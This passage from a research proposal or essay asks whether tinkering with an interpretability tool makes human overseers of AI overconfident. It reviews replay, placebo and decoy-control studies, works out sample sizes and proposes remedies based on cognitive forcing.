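| Live tinkering with decoys | 81 | 59 | 22 |

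In this example, people who watched a recording knew more than people who saw only a static display, and their confidence rose by about the right amount. People who tinkered themselves were 12 points more confident than those who watched the recording, but only 1 point more accurate. That would be good evidence that tinkering makes people overconfident.

The decoy group strengthens the case because its members were nearly as confident as people with real sliders, yet predicted no better than people with no tool. Most of the live group's extra confidence would therefore have appeared even if every label had been wrong. But the live group was 12 points more accurate than the decoy group, so the real tool did teach people something. An organisation with these results might keep the tool and have its overseers watch recordings of other people using it.

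Other results would favour tinkering. If the live group had 80 per cent confidence and 79 per cent accuracy, acting would have added 8 points of confidence and 9 of accuracy over replay. If people with decoys had 62 per cent confidence and 59 per cent accuracy, that would suggest tinkerers notice when a tool makes no sense.

Tinkering could also help without changing either average much. If the live group's confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones better than the replay group's did, live participants would have a better idea of which photographs to check, and probably a lower Brier score.

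### What happened when people watched a replay

Psychologists have already used replay groups to study how people learn by intervening. In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) had people watch four pucks slide around a screen and work out which of two pucks was heavier and whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The live group could drag the pucks with a mouse, while each person in the replay group watched a recording of one live participant. In the first experiment, a third group watched the pucks move untouched.

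Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would get a third right.

| Experiment | Group | Correct on weight | Correct on force | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untouched pucks (24 people) | 46% | 61% | 66.7 |
| 1 | Replay (20) | 45% | 63% | 65.4 |
| 1 | Live (20) | 58% | 73% | 78.5 |
| 2 | Replay, different question (40) | 46% | 57% | 65 |
| 2 | Replay, same question (40) | 50% | 73% | 73 |
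| 2 | Live (40) | 61% | 73% | 72 |

In the first experiment, the live group was 13 points more confident than the replay group and about 11 or 12 points more accurate. Acting therefore seems to have raised both by similar amounts, unlike in the invented example. The confidence slider ran from "not at all" to "very much", so the ratings aren't exact probabilities, but the groups can still be compared.

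The second experiment shows that a replay can include many tests that are irrelevant to the viewer's question. Live participants now knew whether they would have to answer a question about weight or about force, and they chose their actions to suit it. Viewers asked about force got 57 per cent right if they watched someone with the weight question, compared with 73 per cent if they watched someone with the force question.

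The same thing could easily happen with a classifier. If a viewer suspects that background colour causes the errors and the recording shows someone testing "text", the viewer may learn little. Researchers might then credit the live group's advantage to acting, when it came from seeing relevant tests. To reduce this problem, live participants could type what they suspect before each test, and the recording could show it. Viewers would then know the reason for each test, though they would still be following someone else's line of thought.

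When viewers and live participants had the same question, acting didn't make people more confident, with averages of 72 and 73. The two groups also did equally well on force. Live participants did better on weight, perhaps because they often shook a puck to see how far it lagged behind the mouse, and only they knew where the mouse was about to go. A slider offers no such advantage, so tinkering with a classifier may be more like the force question.

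These results count against the idea that acting generally inflates confidence. Klusowski and colleagues likewise found that choosing a lottery ticket or a box rarely made people think they were more likely to win. But people have a good idea of what should happen when two objects collide, because they have handled moving objects all their lives. They have no such experience with a classifier's components, so they may not recognise a bad test when they run one.

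### Empty explanations and sham assistants

Decoy sliders are a kind of placebo, and several studies have tested placebos in other software. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked thirty people to plan meals for their mother with a nutrition app. One version of the app gave no explanations, another gave real ones, and a third gave explanations with no content, such as saying it needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

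On a five-point scale, the median rating for trust in the algorithm was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. The medians for people's feeling that they understood how the app processed the data were 3, 4 and 4. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother liked salad least. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four of the ten people with empty explanations and four of the ten with real ones did.

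With ten people in each group, this is only a hint. If empty explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as four against none would occur about 9 per cent of the time. But Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise they can't tell whether people are responding to the explanation's content or only to its presence.

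Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested a sham AI. Sixty-four people had to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. For half the trials, the researchers told them an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels. On average, people estimated they would get, or had got, about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. Their real accuracy was 90.1 per cent with the supposed AI and 89.4 per cent without, a difference of between one and two letters.

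People expected the AI to help even when the researchers had told them that it made performance worse. In a follow-up, ninety people read that warning. Those who could continue without understanding it expected to get about 20 more letters right with the AI, while those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected only about 3 more. Researchers who want all five groups to start with similar expectations should therefore check that people have understood the instructions.

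However, people in the letter experiment were underconfident. They got about 180 letters right but estimated far fewer, and the sham AI raised their estimates without making them overconfident. The study shows that a tool can change people's estimates of their performance without changing the performance much. The decoy group would test for the same effect.

### Sliders that don't do what they say

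The closest precedent for decoy sliders is *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 social media study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A slider that only shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

Vaccaro later joined a larger test of the same idea. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, others had one that shuffled the posts, and the rest had no setting or an almost useless button. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points, much smaller than in the original study.

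One reason is that most people never touched the controls, and only 28 per cent of those with the fake slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control (the estimated likelihood rose from 8 to 12 per cent), and people who felt in control also tended to be more satisfied. In a study of tinkering, a live group that hardly tinkered would look much like the static group, so the study should require everyone in the live group to make a minimum number of changes, say thirty.

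Decoys can also make people less confident. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. The invented figure of 81 per cent confidence with decoys is therefore very uncertain.

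Some participants will suspect that the sliders are fake. When Kloft and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had believed in the AI, 27 of the 64 said yes, 27 said partly and 10 said no. Researchers should keep the doubters in the analysis, because they may be the people who tested the sliders most carefully. Dropping them would leave a more gullible decoy group to compare with a full live group. Researchers should also report separately how many people noticed and how those people did. If most engineers spot a false label within ten minutes, that would suggest tinkering helps people catch such errors.

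People may also expect to learn more by doing than by watching, and rate themselves higher as a result. In a paper described by the Illinois News Bureau, the psychologists Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and others argue that a comparison group must be kept busy and must also expect to improve as much as the group that gets the real treatment. Researchers could describe the five groups to other people and ask how much they would expect to learn in each. Asking the participants themselves could change their expectations, which is why Hsu and colleagues left out such questions.

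Asking people for a probability with every prediction may have a similar effect, since having to say how sure they are may make them think harder or feel more doubtful. Researchers could ask a random half of each group for yes-or-no predictions only. If both halves are equally accurate, giving probabilities probably didn't affect people's predictions, though it may still have affected how sure they felt.

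The prediction test may also make people perform better than they usually would. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that asking people to predict an AI's output forces them to pay attention to it, which they may not do in ordinary work. All five groups take the same test, so this shouldn't bias the comparisons much, but an overseer at work might do worse than any of the groups.

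### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level, it is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.55, about as large as the gap in felt learning between the two physics classes at Harvard, needs about 52 people per group, or 260 in all. A difference of 0.32, the extra benefit of the changing wheel over the fixed one in the trial by Karny and colleagues, needs about 153 per group, or 765 in all. The PatchLens trial had 61 people in two groups.

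Showing that acting adds *no* accuracy is harder. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, and the live group does 1 point better than the replay group. With 52 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +5 points, so tinkering might have added nearly 5 points. With 153 in each group, the interval would still run from about −1 to +3. Researchers should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, to avoid arguing about it afterwards.

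Recruiting 260 beginners online is easy, but they may not represent professional overseers well. In an early test of PatchLens by Lincroft and colleagues, nine philosophy students gave it an average usability score of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68 for an acceptable tool. People who struggle with the controls may stay modest for reasons that wouldn't apply to someone who uses such tools every week. Professionals may know more about what can go wrong, but years of successes may also have made them confident.

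Buçinca and colleagues used laypeople because experts such as judges and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit. However, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) managed to run a randomised trial with medical professionals in Britain, Ireland and North America, reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. The trial took about twenty months.

Few companies have 260 people who audit models, so researchers may have to test each person twice. Every professional could tinker with one classifier and watch a replay for another, in random order. If scores in the two sessions have a correlation of 0.5, then 26 professionals would give about as much power to detect a difference of 0.55 standard deviations as 104 people in two separate groups. But what someone learns in the first session may affect the second. Decoys make this worse, because people who learn that their sliders were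 fake won't trust the next set.

### Three remedies to test

If tinkering makes people overconfident, an organisation will probably want to keep the tool and change how people use it. Researchers could therefore add groups that tinker live, but with one step added to the process.

One comparison group would write down what they expect before each change and how likely they think it is. Someone who is 90 per cent sure each time that turning down "text" will correct an answer, but is wrong four times out of ten, would learn during the session that they are overconfident. Another group would have to look for a photograph that contradicts their explanation. For example, an engineer who blames the errors on writing in the photographs would have to try photographs without writing.

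For a third group, the tool would apply each change to 500 other photographs and show how many answers the change corrected and how many it made wrong. P8 asked for something like this in the CLIP interviews. This group would see many more results than the others, so an improvement might come from the extra information rather than greater caution. An organisation might not mind which of these caused the improvement. The researchers should keep those 500 photographs out of the final test.

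Nobody seems to have tested these steps with model internals. The nearest evidence comes from studies that make people think before they see an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait thirty seconds, or click to ask for it.

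| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first helped them considerably when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people with no AI. But it made no difference overall. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that when the AI was right, people who got advice at once were right on about 72 per cent of meals, while people who had to think first were right on about 67 per cent. Thinking first may have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad. A remedy for overconfidence from tinkering could likewise make engineers doubt sound conclusions as well as unsound ones.

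People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. Overseers may well enjoy thinking more than the average online worker, but a deadline could cancel that advantage.

More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three methods of forcing people to think all failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions work in which such methods made people rely on an AI more. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who saw part of an AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer with no explanation. Those who saw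 the full explanation did better still, so withholding information to make people think had no advantage over showing it.

The tasks in that last study were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling, where a full explanation makes an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task oneself. The 500 photographs therefore seem a good place to start, because the tool does the checking and the engineer only reads two numbers.

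The best evidence on looking for a breaking case comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, others had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and the rest had to do both or neither.

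People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from people who did nothing extra. This isn't encouraging for a remedy that asks engineers to imagine how they might be wrong. But people in this study could only think about a "what if" question, while an engineer with a slider can test it and see the result.

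The main results are also hard to reconcile with a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with doing nothing extra. People also did better on drafts with errors, the reverse of the raw results, so the analysis may have right and wrong coded backwards. Until someone checks, it would be unwise to choose a remedy based on this study.

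Ghosh and colleagues also found that people rated doing both exercises as most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate than either exercise alone. Researchers therefore shouldn't choose between remedies by asking engineers which they liked. A fall in average confidence isn't enough to show that a remedy works either, because a good remedy would lower confidence mainly on the predictions that turn out wrong.

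Testing the three remedies in separate groups of 52, alongside 52 people who tinker without one, would take 208 people and could detect a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. Researchers could detect a smaller difference with the same 208 people by randomly deciding, separately for each person, whether they make predictions, whether they look for a breaking case and whether they see the wider results. Each remedy would then be tested by comparing about 104 people who got it with about 104 who didn't, which could detect a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. However, some people would get all three remedies in the same 45 minutes and might have little time left to tinker.
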